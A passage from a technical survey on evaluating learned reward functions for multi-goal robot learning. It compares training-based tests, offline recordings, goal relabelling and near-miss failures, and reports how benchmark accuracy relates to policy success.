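To see how often this matters, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random sets of weights and treated them as estimates of a user's weights. They drew the user's weights from the same 100 sets. They calculated each estimate's relative reward in one version of a task and in several others, then measured how well the relative reward in the first version predicted those in the others. They repeated this with 40 random seeds.

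| Task | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a small robot near people | 0.44 | −0.50 and 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Driving a car in traffic | 0.48 | −0.57 and 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks with a robot arm | 0.80 | −0.21 and 1.00 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that the result on one goal explains only about 19% of the variation on another. For the car, the ranking of the estimates carried over much better than their exact rewards, which helps someone who only wants to pick the best reward function. But in all three tasks, doing well on one version sometimes went with doing worse on another. Some versions of the car task were also so easy for most users that nearly every estimate did well, so training on them would reveal very little.

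These correlations may be higher than they would be for learned rewards. Random weights produce many bad estimates, which are easy to tell apart from good ones. Each estimate also used the same weights for every goal. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can be accurate for cups but not for plates, so its results on different goals could be less closely related.

### How many goals to test

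The alternative is to train policies for only a random sample of goals. If σ is the standard deviation of regret across goals, the standard error of the average regret over n goals is σ/√n. The chance of missing a failure that affects a share p of all goals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses σ = 0.3, on a scale where the worst possible regret is 1, and p = 2%.

| Goals tested | Standard error of the average | Chance of missing the failure |
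|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 82% |
| 36 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 149 | 0.025 | 4.9% |

A sample of 36 goals gives a fairly good estimate of the average, but almost half the time it includes no goal that fails. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 149 goals. As a rule of thumb, the number required is 3/p, where p is the fraction of goals that fail, so a failure that affects 1% of goals requires a sample of about 300.

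These figures assume a very large number of goals. If the household robot has 200 goals, the failure affects four of them, and a sample of 105 is enough. With 10 rewards and 3 seeds, that is still 3,150 training runs, more than half the original number.

The tester also has to choose between adding goals and adding seeds. Let σ_s be the standard deviation between seeds on the same goal. With G goals and S seeds for each, the variance of the average is

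σ²/G + σ_s²/(GS)

For a fixed number of runs, GS, the second term is constant. The first term shrinks as G grows, so one seed per goal gives the best estimate of the average. For example, with σ = 0.3 and σ_s = 0.2, the standard error from 108 runs is 0.054 with 36 goals and three seeds each, and 0.035 with 108 goals and one seed each.

A tester who trains with only one seed per goal can't tell whether a policy failed because of the learned reward or because of bad luck. To find the goals on which the reward fails, the tester has to repeat the failed runs with new seeds and train on the true reward for comparison.

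Testing all the reward functions on the same goals also reduces the number of training runs needed, because some goals are hard whichever reward function is used. If two reward functions' regrets have a correlation of 0.8 across goals, the difference between their average regrets has a standard error of 0.03 with 36 shared goals, compared with 0.07 with a separate sample of 36 goals for each.

### Ways to avoid separate training

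Several methods can cover all the goals without training a policy from scratch for each one. The table shows how much work each method takes for 10 rewards and 200 goals, with 3 seeds for any training.

| Method | Work |
|---|---|
| Separate policies | 6,000 training runs |
| One policy that takes the goal as an input | 30 longer training runs |
| Exact planning | 2,000 planning problems |
| A family of policies trained in advance | 3 long training runs, then 6,000 quick selections |
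| Learning from one recorded dataset | 6,000 training runs without new data, or 30 if one policy covers all goals |

Each of these methods can also make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

### One policy for all goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes multi-goal learning as a set of problems that differ only in their reward functions. The physics is the same for every goal, so what the arm learns while reaching for the shelf can help it reach the sink.

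Andrychowicz and colleagues used this fact in a method called hindsight experience replay. After each attempt, the algorithm stores the attempt with its original goal and again with other goals, such as the one the agent happened to achieve. In one test, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved this for strings of up to 13 bits, and for up to 50 bits with hindsight experience replay.

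Hindsight replay requires a rule that takes any state and finds a goal which that state satisfies. If the tester also uses this rule to mark the relabelled attempts as successes, the policy learns partly from correct labels, and a bad learned reward may pass the test. The learned reward should therefore score the relabelled attempts as well.

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, went further and updated the policy for every goal after every step. Their network, LEO, takes a state and outputs value estimates for all goals at once. They tested it in Craftax, a survival game with 512 goals that range from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. Learning about all 512 goals slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one. LEO was 264 times faster than relabelling each step with every goal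 separately.

These speeds depend on the rewards for all goals being readily available, as they are in a game. A learned reward would have to score every step for every goal. LEO's performance levelled off at around 500 million steps, which would require 256 billion scores, unless the reward network could also handle all goals in one pass.

Sharing a network also affects how well the policy does on each goal. LEO made progress on many hard goals that other methods failed to learn, but often did worse than they did on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, even when the agent pursues only one. They largely solved the problem by using LEO to train a second network that is given the goal from the start. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than a similar algorithm with hindsight replay.

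In the experiments with the simulated human body, separate policies reached 98% of the 50 target poses, while a single policy trained for all the poses with the same reward signal reached 44%. The first figure uses the best of five seeds and the second is an average, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A tester who saw only the shared policy might blame the reward for failures caused by using one policy for every pose.

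A shared policy can also hide faults in the reward. If the reward is correct for putting bowls on the shelf but wrong for cups, the policy may still handle cups correctly because of what it learned from bowls. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on one category of prompts predicted PPO results in another, which may reflect a similar influence between goals.

### Planning with known dynamics

If the tester knows exactly what each action does and there are few states, they can compute the best policy for a reward without trial and error. A weak learning algorithm or an unlucky random seed then can't affect the result.

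Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, did this with a single reward function that took a written command and a view of the surroundings as inputs. The commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", and the 1,413 tasks were spread across 76 simulated house layouts. The researchers divided each house into a grid and calculated the best policy for each task. They also trained policies on the same rewards with DQN, a standard algorithm that isn't given the layout.

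The table compares a reward learned from demonstrations with one fitted directly to the true rewards. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demonstrations | Planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| From demonstrations | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| From true rewards | Planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
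| From true rewards | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Planning shows that the second reward is much better than the first, especially in new houses, but the two look equally useless when judged by DQN. DQN fails because a random policy almost never reaches the goal, so the agent rarely sees the large reward there.

But planning can hide a practical problem. When Fu and colleagues added a shaping term to help DQN find the goal, success in new houses rose to 57.5% for the reward fitted to true rewards but only 14.9% for the one learned from demonstrations. They suggest that the reward from demonstrations contains small random variations, which don't matter in planning because it takes the large reward at the goal into account, but which mislead an agent that hasn't found the goal yet. Planning therefore shows which behaviour a reward favours, while training with DQN tests whether that algorithm can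 learn it.

Exact planning works only for small problems. For the simulated human body, Tirinzoni and colleagues used an approximate planner with access to the simulator. The planner took at least 30 minutes to complete a 10-second episode and earned about 71% as much reward as policies trained separately.

### Policies trained in advance

Another approach trains a large family of policies before anyone has chosen a reward. It starts by counting where a policy goes. Let M(s) be the expected number of times the policy enters state s, with later visits discounted by γ per step. If the reward r depends only on the state entered, the policy's return is

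G = Σ M(s) r(s)

In the cup example, the direct arm moves the cup into the gripper and then, one step later, onto the shelf, so M is 1 for the gripper and 0.9 for the shelf. A reward of 10 for the shelf gives a return of 9, as before. If the reward were 5 for the gripper and 0 for the shelf, the same values of M would give a return of 5, without the arm making another attempt.

These counts give the return of one policy under any such reward, but finding the best policy takes a second step. *Successor features* describe each state by a list of numbers φ(s) and approximate the reward by a weighted sum of them:

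r(s) ≈ φ(s)·z

During training, the agent learns a policy for each of many weight vectors z. When someone supplies a reward, linear regression on a sample of its scores finds the best-fitting z, and the agent uses the matching policy. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the standard procedure. A related method, *forward-backward representations*, learns the features and the visit counts together. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method can in theory represent any reward, while successor features are limited by the features chosen in advance.

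Tirinzoni and colleagues built a forward-backward model for the simulated human body. Scoring the recorded states with a new reward, finding the policy and running it took about 12 seconds in total. At that speed, testing 10 rewards on each of 200 goals would take less than 7 hours once the model was trained.

The main weakness is that the regression can lose part of the reward. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the chosen policy is optimal, apart from errors in training. Ollivier proves a version of this result in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025). If the reward is not such a sum, the regression may remove crucial parts of the task, as Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues point out in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). Suppose the features record where a cup is but not how hard the gripper squeezes it. A penalty for crushing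 the cup would then have no effect on the policy. For the same reason, a learned reward that wrongly encouraged crushing could pass the test.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the regression alone can affect the result. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rate with ordinary regression was 74.3% with 50 features and 9.2% with 500, although the reward was the same. Ordinary regression tries to fit all states equally well, so when most states have a low reward, it may fit the few important ones badly. A modified method that ranks high-reward states above low-reward ones succeeded 87.7% of the time with 50 features and 79.6% with 500.

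Tu and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss of true reward:

Loss ≤ (difference in visit counts) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

The first factor compares the visit counts of the chosen policy and the optimal one. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so a badly fitted reward does no harm if it still leads to the right behaviour.

The policy chosen for a task may not be the best one in the family. Sikchi and colleagues used two methods to search for better values of z while the agent practised on the task, and improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. Tu and colleagues tried both methods on other tasks, with 20 episodes of practice, and neither beat ordinary regression on average. Performance also depends on the model. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the average return for one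 crawling reward was 26 with a plain forward-backward model, 52 with a successor-feature model called HILP and 192 with Tirinzoni and colleagues' model, which also learns from human movements.

That use of human movements helps produce good behaviour, but it also hides omissions in the reward that a test should reveal. The model earned 61% as much reward as separately trained policies, yet human judges found that both completed the tasks about equally often. They considered the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and those of the separate policies in only 4%. Many of the rewards didn't specify that the body should move naturally, and the model learned this from the human data instead.

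### Learning from one recorded dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. The tester can record one dataset, score every step with each learned reward and train on the results. The tester then needs a robot or simulator only to try out the finished policies, but the number of training runs stays the same unless one policy covers all the goals.

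A policy can do well in this test even if the reward is worthless. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Policies trained on many of these datasets still performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

They trace this to a combination of cautious algorithms and favourable data. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show. If the recordings contain mostly sensible behaviour, a policy that stays close to them will behave sensibly whatever the reward. In one example, an agent had to reach a key without touching lava. The recordings stopped whenever an agent touched the lava, so the longest recordings were those in which the agent reached the key. An algorithm biased towards staying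 within the data learned to reach the key when trained on any of the three wrong rewards.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked which datasets are suitable for testing learned rewards. For three of their 17 datasets, the table shows the returns of policies trained on the true reward, a constant reward and a reward of zero.

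| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, expert behaviour | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| One-legged hopper, medium-quality behaviour | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Medium maze, movement between random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

Only the maze data can be used to test whether a learned reward is good. Just five of the 17 datasets met the researchers' standard for a clear difference between true and uninformative rewards. The reward mattered most when the data were random or covered many tasks, which is encouraging for tests with many goals. However, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that training a policy from purely random behaviour is generally difficult.

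That paper therefore reports two reference scores for each task, one from training on the true reward and one from training on zeros. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also checks random and negative rewards before using a dataset. A tester can use the two reference scores to calculate Wen and colleagues' measure, the share of gain, with the policy trained on zeros as the starting point. In the maze, a learned reward whose policy earned 100 would score 65%. For the expert runner, the measure is meaningless because training on zeros gave a better policy than training on the true reward.

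Offline learning has another limitation that reference scores don't remove. An algorithm that stays close to the data won't find high-scoring behaviour elsewhere, so a reward like Mirage could pass the test if the recordings never came near its faulty state. A policy later trained on that reward by trial and error could still reach that state.

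## Scoring one reward on many goals with recorded behaviour

A tester who can't train a policy for each of 200 goals can still check how the reward function scores recorded behaviour. One recording can test the reward function on many goals. If a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf, the recording is a success for "put the cup on the shelf" and a failure for "put the bowl on the shelf", so the reward function should score it higher for the first goal than for the second.

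### A table of recordings and goals

The test cases form a table with a row for each recording and a column for each goal. Each cell shows whether the recorded behaviour actually achieved that goal.

| Recording | Put the cup on the shelf | Put the bowl on the shelf | Pick up the cup | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm puts the cup on the shelf | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Arm puts the bowl on the shelf | No | Yes | No | No |
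| Arm lifts the cup and drops it | No | No | Yes | No |

Three recordings and four goals make twelve test cases. A fifth goal would add three more without any extra robot time.

*Goal relabelling* means keeping a recorded behaviour fixed and scoring it against a different goal. Matthews and colleagues explain that this is valid because the goal does not affect how the world responds to an action, so a recording made for one goal can be given the rewards for another. Hindsight experience replay uses relabelling to train policies, whereas a tester uses it to check the reward function and therefore needs correct answers from a source other than that function, such as a simulator or a person.

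Relabelling also saves labelling time. Labelling 50 separate recordings for each of 200 goals takes 167 hours at one minute per recording. If the tester instead labels each of 1,000 recordings for ten goals, producing the same 10,000 labels in total takes about 31 hours, assuming one minute to watch each recording and five seconds to give each answer.

These labels are worth less than 10,000 independent ones, because a reward function that misreads a video will often be wrong about several goals at once. If each recording has m labels and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of c, then n labels estimate the average error about as well as

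n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With m = 10 and c = 0.2, the 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), operators recorded 101,789 attempts to insert or remove a small, medium or large gear with a real robot. Annotators labelled every attempt for all six tasks, producing more than 610,000 labels.

### Why random wrong goals are too easy

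The easiest way to get examples of failure is to pair a successful recording with the instruction from a different recording. *ReWiND* (2025) and *Robometer* present this test as a grid of videos and instructions. A good reward function gives high scores where the video matches the instruction and low scores everywhere else.

Most of these mismatches are easy to detect. Suppose 10 of the 200 household goals involve the cup, and a reward function checks only whether the arm moved the right object. If a recording shows the cup going onto the shelf and fails the other 199 goals, the reward function correctly rejects 190 of them, or 95%. But it wrongly accepts the other nine, such as "put the cup in the sink". A tester who picks wrong goals at random would rarely choose one of these *near-miss goals*, which the behaviour comes close to achieving.

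Near misses matter because a policy in training produces them. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model Robometer had a ROC-AUC of 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but 0.539, barely better than chance, for separating successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

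The overall figure hides this weakness because it is a weighted average:

Overall = λ × (successes against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (successes against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so λ is about 0.17. The ROC-AUC against other failures must then be about 0.91, and it has a weight of 83% in the overall figure.

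Luo and colleagues trained policies on two learned rewards and on the simulator's record of whether the arm completed the task. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Most failures make little progress and score low, but opening the wrong drawer scores about as high as a success. Training on the learned rewards therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. On a real arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true completion. The overall ROC-AUC and the rising success rate would not have revealed this problem.

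A swapped goal can also be so similar to the original that the recorded behaviour achieves both. For example, a robot that picks up a cup and puts it on a shelf has achieved both "put the cup on the shelf" and "pick up the cup". If the tester assumes that every swapped goal was a failure, a reward function that correctly recognises the success will be marked wrong. *CounterAlign* (2026), which uses swapped instructions to train a robot model, therefore selects instructions from a middle range of similarity, because less similar ones are trivial to reject and more similar ones may still describe what the robot did. In a test set, people can check each label, so the tester can include the closest goals too.

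### Early results with rewards for instructions

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together on instructions for arranging blocks. The reward model's examples of success were finished arrangements from a fixed dataset, and its examples of failure were arrangements the policy had reached. These failures include the mistakes the policy makes, but the labels become less accurate as the policy improves, because more of the arrangements labelled as failures are successes.

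Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the 75% of the policy's arrangements that the reward model scored highest, and using only the rest as examples of failure. The reward model's accuracy then peaked at 99.5%, and the policy succeeded 99.5% of the time. When they discarded fewer arrangements, accuracy and success both rose faster at first and later declined. This is an early sign that the two rise and fall together, but the reward model and the policy were learning from each other, so it doesn't show that accuracy measured in advance would have predicted success.

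The policy did as well on the 10% of instructions withheld from training as on the others. The reward model also remained useful when the environment changed. After the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the reward model frozen raised it to 69.3%.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) compares accuracy on recordings with the results of training. The rewards came from CLIP models, which measure how well a picture matches text. The agent received a reward when the picture matched its goal clearly better than it matched other goals from the task list. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their precision and recall on recorded attempts in a simulated house improved. Agents trained on the larger models also earned more true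 reward on tasks withheld from training.

Baumli and colleagues saw no over-optimisation within their training budget, but a later paper, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), reports it in a policy trained only on the scores of an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task, because the model's scores often indicated success too early.

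Du and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar goals may not carry over to new ones. In a simulated house, a purpose-built success detector was 80.6% accurate on new attempts at familiar tasks but only 49.9% accurate on new tasks, no better than guessing. Flamingo, a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same data, fell from 83.4% to 59.3%. Human annotators were about 88% accurate.

Du and colleagues also trained policies to insert the large gear, one of the gear tasks. A detector built for that task alone was 99.1% accurate, compared with 95.0% for a Flamingo model that covered all six tasks. Policies trained to copy the attempts each detector accepted succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, respectively. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the experiment can't show whether the extra accuracy helped. Copying accepted attempts is also a mild test, because the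 policy doesn't search for behaviour that fools the detector. When they switched to a camera on the other side, the specialised detector's accuracy fell to 50.9% and Flamingo's only to 89.7%.

### Turning successes into failures

Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so testers have few failures to use. For their RoboReward dataset, Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful recordings. They started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot, and used at most 1,200 recordings from each dataset in it. They added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by robot policies, including failed ones.

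*Counterfactual relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. One model describes the video in detail, and further steps propose instructions that the same behaviour would satisfy only partly or not at all. A final check rejects examples whose score doesn't fit the video. Lee and colleagues describe this as the inverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes. For a video of an arm putting a cup on a shelf, the scores might be:

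| Score | Meaning | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every requirement met | Put the cup on the shelf |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Put the cup on the shelf with its handle to the left |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement missed | Put the cup and the bowl on the shelf |
| 2 | A small step towards the goal | Put the cup in the sink and wash it |
| 1 | No relevant change | Open the drawer |

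*Clipping* keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. If the video stops when the arm has only just grasped the cup, it becomes an example of partial progress.

The result was 54,135 examples: 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. Lee and colleagues split the recordings by original task description, so no description appeared in more than one group. People checked every test example and discarded any whose score the video didn't justify.

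They tested 22 models, including two of their own. The table shows the mean absolute error of seven of them on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average over all datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

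These averages hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error but an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. On a dataset where GPT-5's error was 1.174, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model, 0.395. Someone choosing a reward model for a particular robot would learn more from the errors on the most similar dataset than from the average error.

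The average also gives little weight to natural failures. Judging from the published figures, it counts each dataset equally, so RoboArena's 1,000 recordings account for only 4% to 5% of it, even though they make up more than a third of the test set. On RoboArena alone, Qwen3-VL 8B scores slightly better than GPT-5 mini, although its average over all datasets is much worse.

When the 4B model was trained without relabelled and clipped examples, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures prepare the model for a wider range of robots and scenes. Part of the gain may also come from the test itself, because the failures in the other datasets were made by the same relabelling and clipping. The RoboArena results show no sign that training on artificial failures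 improves the scoring of natural ones.

### Accuracy and training results in RoboReward

To test whether accuracy predicts training results, Lee and colleagues used three simulated tasks in which the simulator supplies true progress scores. They fine-tuned a reward model on these scores and saved copies at different stages, from the untrained model to the finished one. They then used each copy to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The correlation between the copies' accuracy on held-out recordings and the policies' success was 0.83.

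That result supports direct evaluation, but it doesn't concern the benchmark with many goals. Each reward model was tested on recordings of the same tasks that the policies trained on. A low average error across hundreds of goals may still be weak evidence about any one of them.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a real arm for two tasks that the reward models had not seen in training. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

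| Reward used in training | Benchmark error | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks. But there were only two models to compare, so a benchmark with no predictive value would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

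*Robometer* reports similar agreement. In a real pick-up task, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. Robometer had also ranked recorded attempts better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.64 compared with 0.50. RoboReward tended to give top scores for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. *Robometer* also compares three versions of the model. Their τ on recordings of simulated tasks was 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92, and the version with the highest τ trained policies fastest on both tasks tested.

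### Rewording the same goal

Testers can also use the same recordings, without new scores, to check that the reward stays the same when they reword the instruction without changing its meaning. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,390 of the RoboReward test recordings and their instructions with 21,673 rewordings, about nine for each. Three language models removed any rewording that seemed to change the meaning. In a sample of 210, the models caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that human annotators objected to.

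Jeung and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same recording a score of 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. The table shows the percentage of recordings with such a contradiction.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Goal state in place of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
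| RoboReward 8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

One contradictory pair is enough to count, so these percentages grow with the number of rewordings. GPT-5.1 gave only 10.1% of the rewordings in the last column a different verdict from the original instruction. RoboReward had an advantage because its training examples came from the same sources as the test recordings.

This fault may not show up in the average error. When Jeung and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several recorded attempts, models with more contradictions picked worse attempts than models with a similar average error but fewer contradictions. A household robot would face the same problem whenever two people asked for the same thing in different words.

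### Weaker correlations on a real robot

*The Right Kind of Wrong* reports much weaker agreement between offline scores and training results. The researchers adapted Robometer to five tabletop tasks using failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, a robot policy, a person doing the task and a simulator. For three of the tasks, they trained policies on the original Robometer and on each of the four adapted versions, which gave 15 pairs of reward and task.

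The offline test used 250 attempts, 50 for each task. Accuracy at ranking the attempts had a correlation of 0.40 with success after training, and accuracy at telling successes from failures had a correlation of 0.24. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.14 to 0.76.

The offline test did identify one broken reward. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer scored the scene at about half of full progress before the arm had moved anything. Training on this reward cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. Of the 15 pairs, this was the only one with both a poor offline score and a poor training result.

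Among the other rewards, a better offline score did not reliably mean a better policy. For example, Robometer adapted with simulated failures gave a failed pouring attempt almost the same scores as the original Robometer did, but training with the adapted version led to a 60% success rate, compared with 35% for the original.

Several features of the experiment could have weakened the correlations. *The Right Kind of Wrong* used one training run for each pair and 20 trials for each policy. A success rate of 50% over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. The training reward also included a person's verdict on whether each attempt had succeeded, so a policy could improve even if the learned part of the reward was poor. The researchers also chose the adapted versions that had done best on the same 250 attempts, which removed weaker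 rewards from the comparison.

### Whether the range of quality explains the difference

One possible reason for the gap between 0.83 and 0.40 is that Lee and colleagues compared rewards that varied more in quality. Their rewards ranged from an untrained model to a finished one, while *The Right Kind of Wrong* compared a strong reward model with four refinements of it. Neither paper tests this explanation.

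A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the correlation in a varied set of rewards. In a narrower set whose accuracies have only u times the standard deviation, the expected correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.83 drops to 0.40 when u is 0.29, so a set with 29% of the original spread would be enough to produce the lower figure. The formula assumes that success rises linearly with accuracy and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Malik and colleagues' results for language models fit this explanation, since their correlation of 0.72 depended on three poor reward models.

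The range of quality probably doesn't explain everything, because the 15 pairs included a badly broken reward and the trained policies' success rates ranged from 5% to 100%. The three tasks also differed in difficulty, so a mediocre reward for lifting a lid could lead to a higher success rate than a good reward for stacking cups.

Noise from the small number of trials probably explains only a little of the gap. If the policies' real success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, estimating each rate from 20 trials would lower a correlation of 0.83 to about 0.76. The human verdicts in the training reward may have mattered more. Training policies on several good and several bad rewards for the same task, with no human verdicts, would separate these explanations.

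### Three types of reward under the same training

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured offline accuracy and training results for three types of reward. The first indicates which of two moments is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress from 0 to 1, and the third indicates whether the task is complete. For each type, they compared the vision-language model Qwen3-VL before and after fine-tuning. They then used PPO to train a robot policy in simulation with each version supplying the reward.

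| Type of reward | Offline measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Policy success, before | Policy success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Kendall's τ | 0.257 | 0.296 | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Progress | Mean absolute error | 0.378 | 0.302 | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Completion | Accuracy | 69.2% | 69.4% | 57.6% | 57.0% |

The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time, and training on the simulator's own reward raised this to 60.7%. Fine-tuning made the comparison and progress rewards more accurate, and the policies trained on them improved. It hardly changed the accuracy of the completion reward, and the policy trained on that reward didn't improve either. Within each type, offline accuracy therefore indicated whether fine-tuning the reward would improve the policy. It couldn't show which type would work best, because accuracy is measured differently for each.

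The differences are small, and each success rate comes from a single trained policy. The published spread of one to three points covers only repeated evaluations of that policy, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training.

After the same training with RoboReward 8B, the policy had a success rate of 53.4%, slightly lower than before training, even though RoboReward 8B ranked first on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. With Robometer, the success rate was 57.4%. Wu and colleagues' experiment may have put RoboReward at a disadvantage because it required a new score every ten steps, while RoboReward's developers had trained it to score a whole attempt at the end.

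Wu and colleagues also found that a reward's measured accuracy depends on which policy was recorded. The same progress reward ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly in recordings of the starting policy and 93.4% in recordings of a trained policy. The trained policy reached successful states more often, which may have made its recordings easier to score. Accuracy measured on expert recordings could likewise overstate how well a reward scores a policy that still fails most of the time.

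### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Adding goals to the table doesn't add any behaviour. As Matthews and colleagues point out, a relabelled recording is off-policy, meaning that a policy pursuing the new goal would generally have acted differently. For example, an arm trained to put a cup on a shelf might learn to hold the cup near the camera so that it appears to be on the shelf. An arm trained for any other goal is unlikely to do this, so relabelling its recordings is unlikely to reveal the fault in the reward.

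Recordings often lack even ordinary bad behaviour. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading reward models for robots gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only superficially completed the task. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of recorded failures, which are costly to collect and which dataset makers often filter out or withhold.

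Recordings of the policy that is about to be trained are more informative. Luo and colleagues used them to predict the effect of training in a second task, in which an arm had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. Their rule was that an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. They applied this rule to the starting policy's attempts and predicted that training with Robometer would make stacking the decoy more common in one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

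The rule in Luo and colleagues' experiment needs examples of the faulty outcome, so it can't warn of behaviour that the starting policy never shows or shows too rarely to appear in the sample. Scoring the same recordings against 200 goals instead of one doesn't help. Training on the cup goal can uncover such behaviour because it produces many more attempts, and each high reward for holding the cup in front of the camera makes the policy more likely to do it again.

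## Combining accuracy on all goals with training on a few

Recordings don't include behaviour that appears only during training. A tester can therefore measure the reward function's accuracy on every goal, train policies for a small sample of goals, and use the accuracy scores to estimate the training results for the rest.

### A procedure in six steps

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

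1. Score the reward function on labelled recordings for every goal, including near misses and reworded instructions, and reject it if it is clearly broken. The cutoff should be low. Accuracy has identified very bad reward functions but has often ranked decent ones wrongly, so a strict cutoff would throw away good ones.

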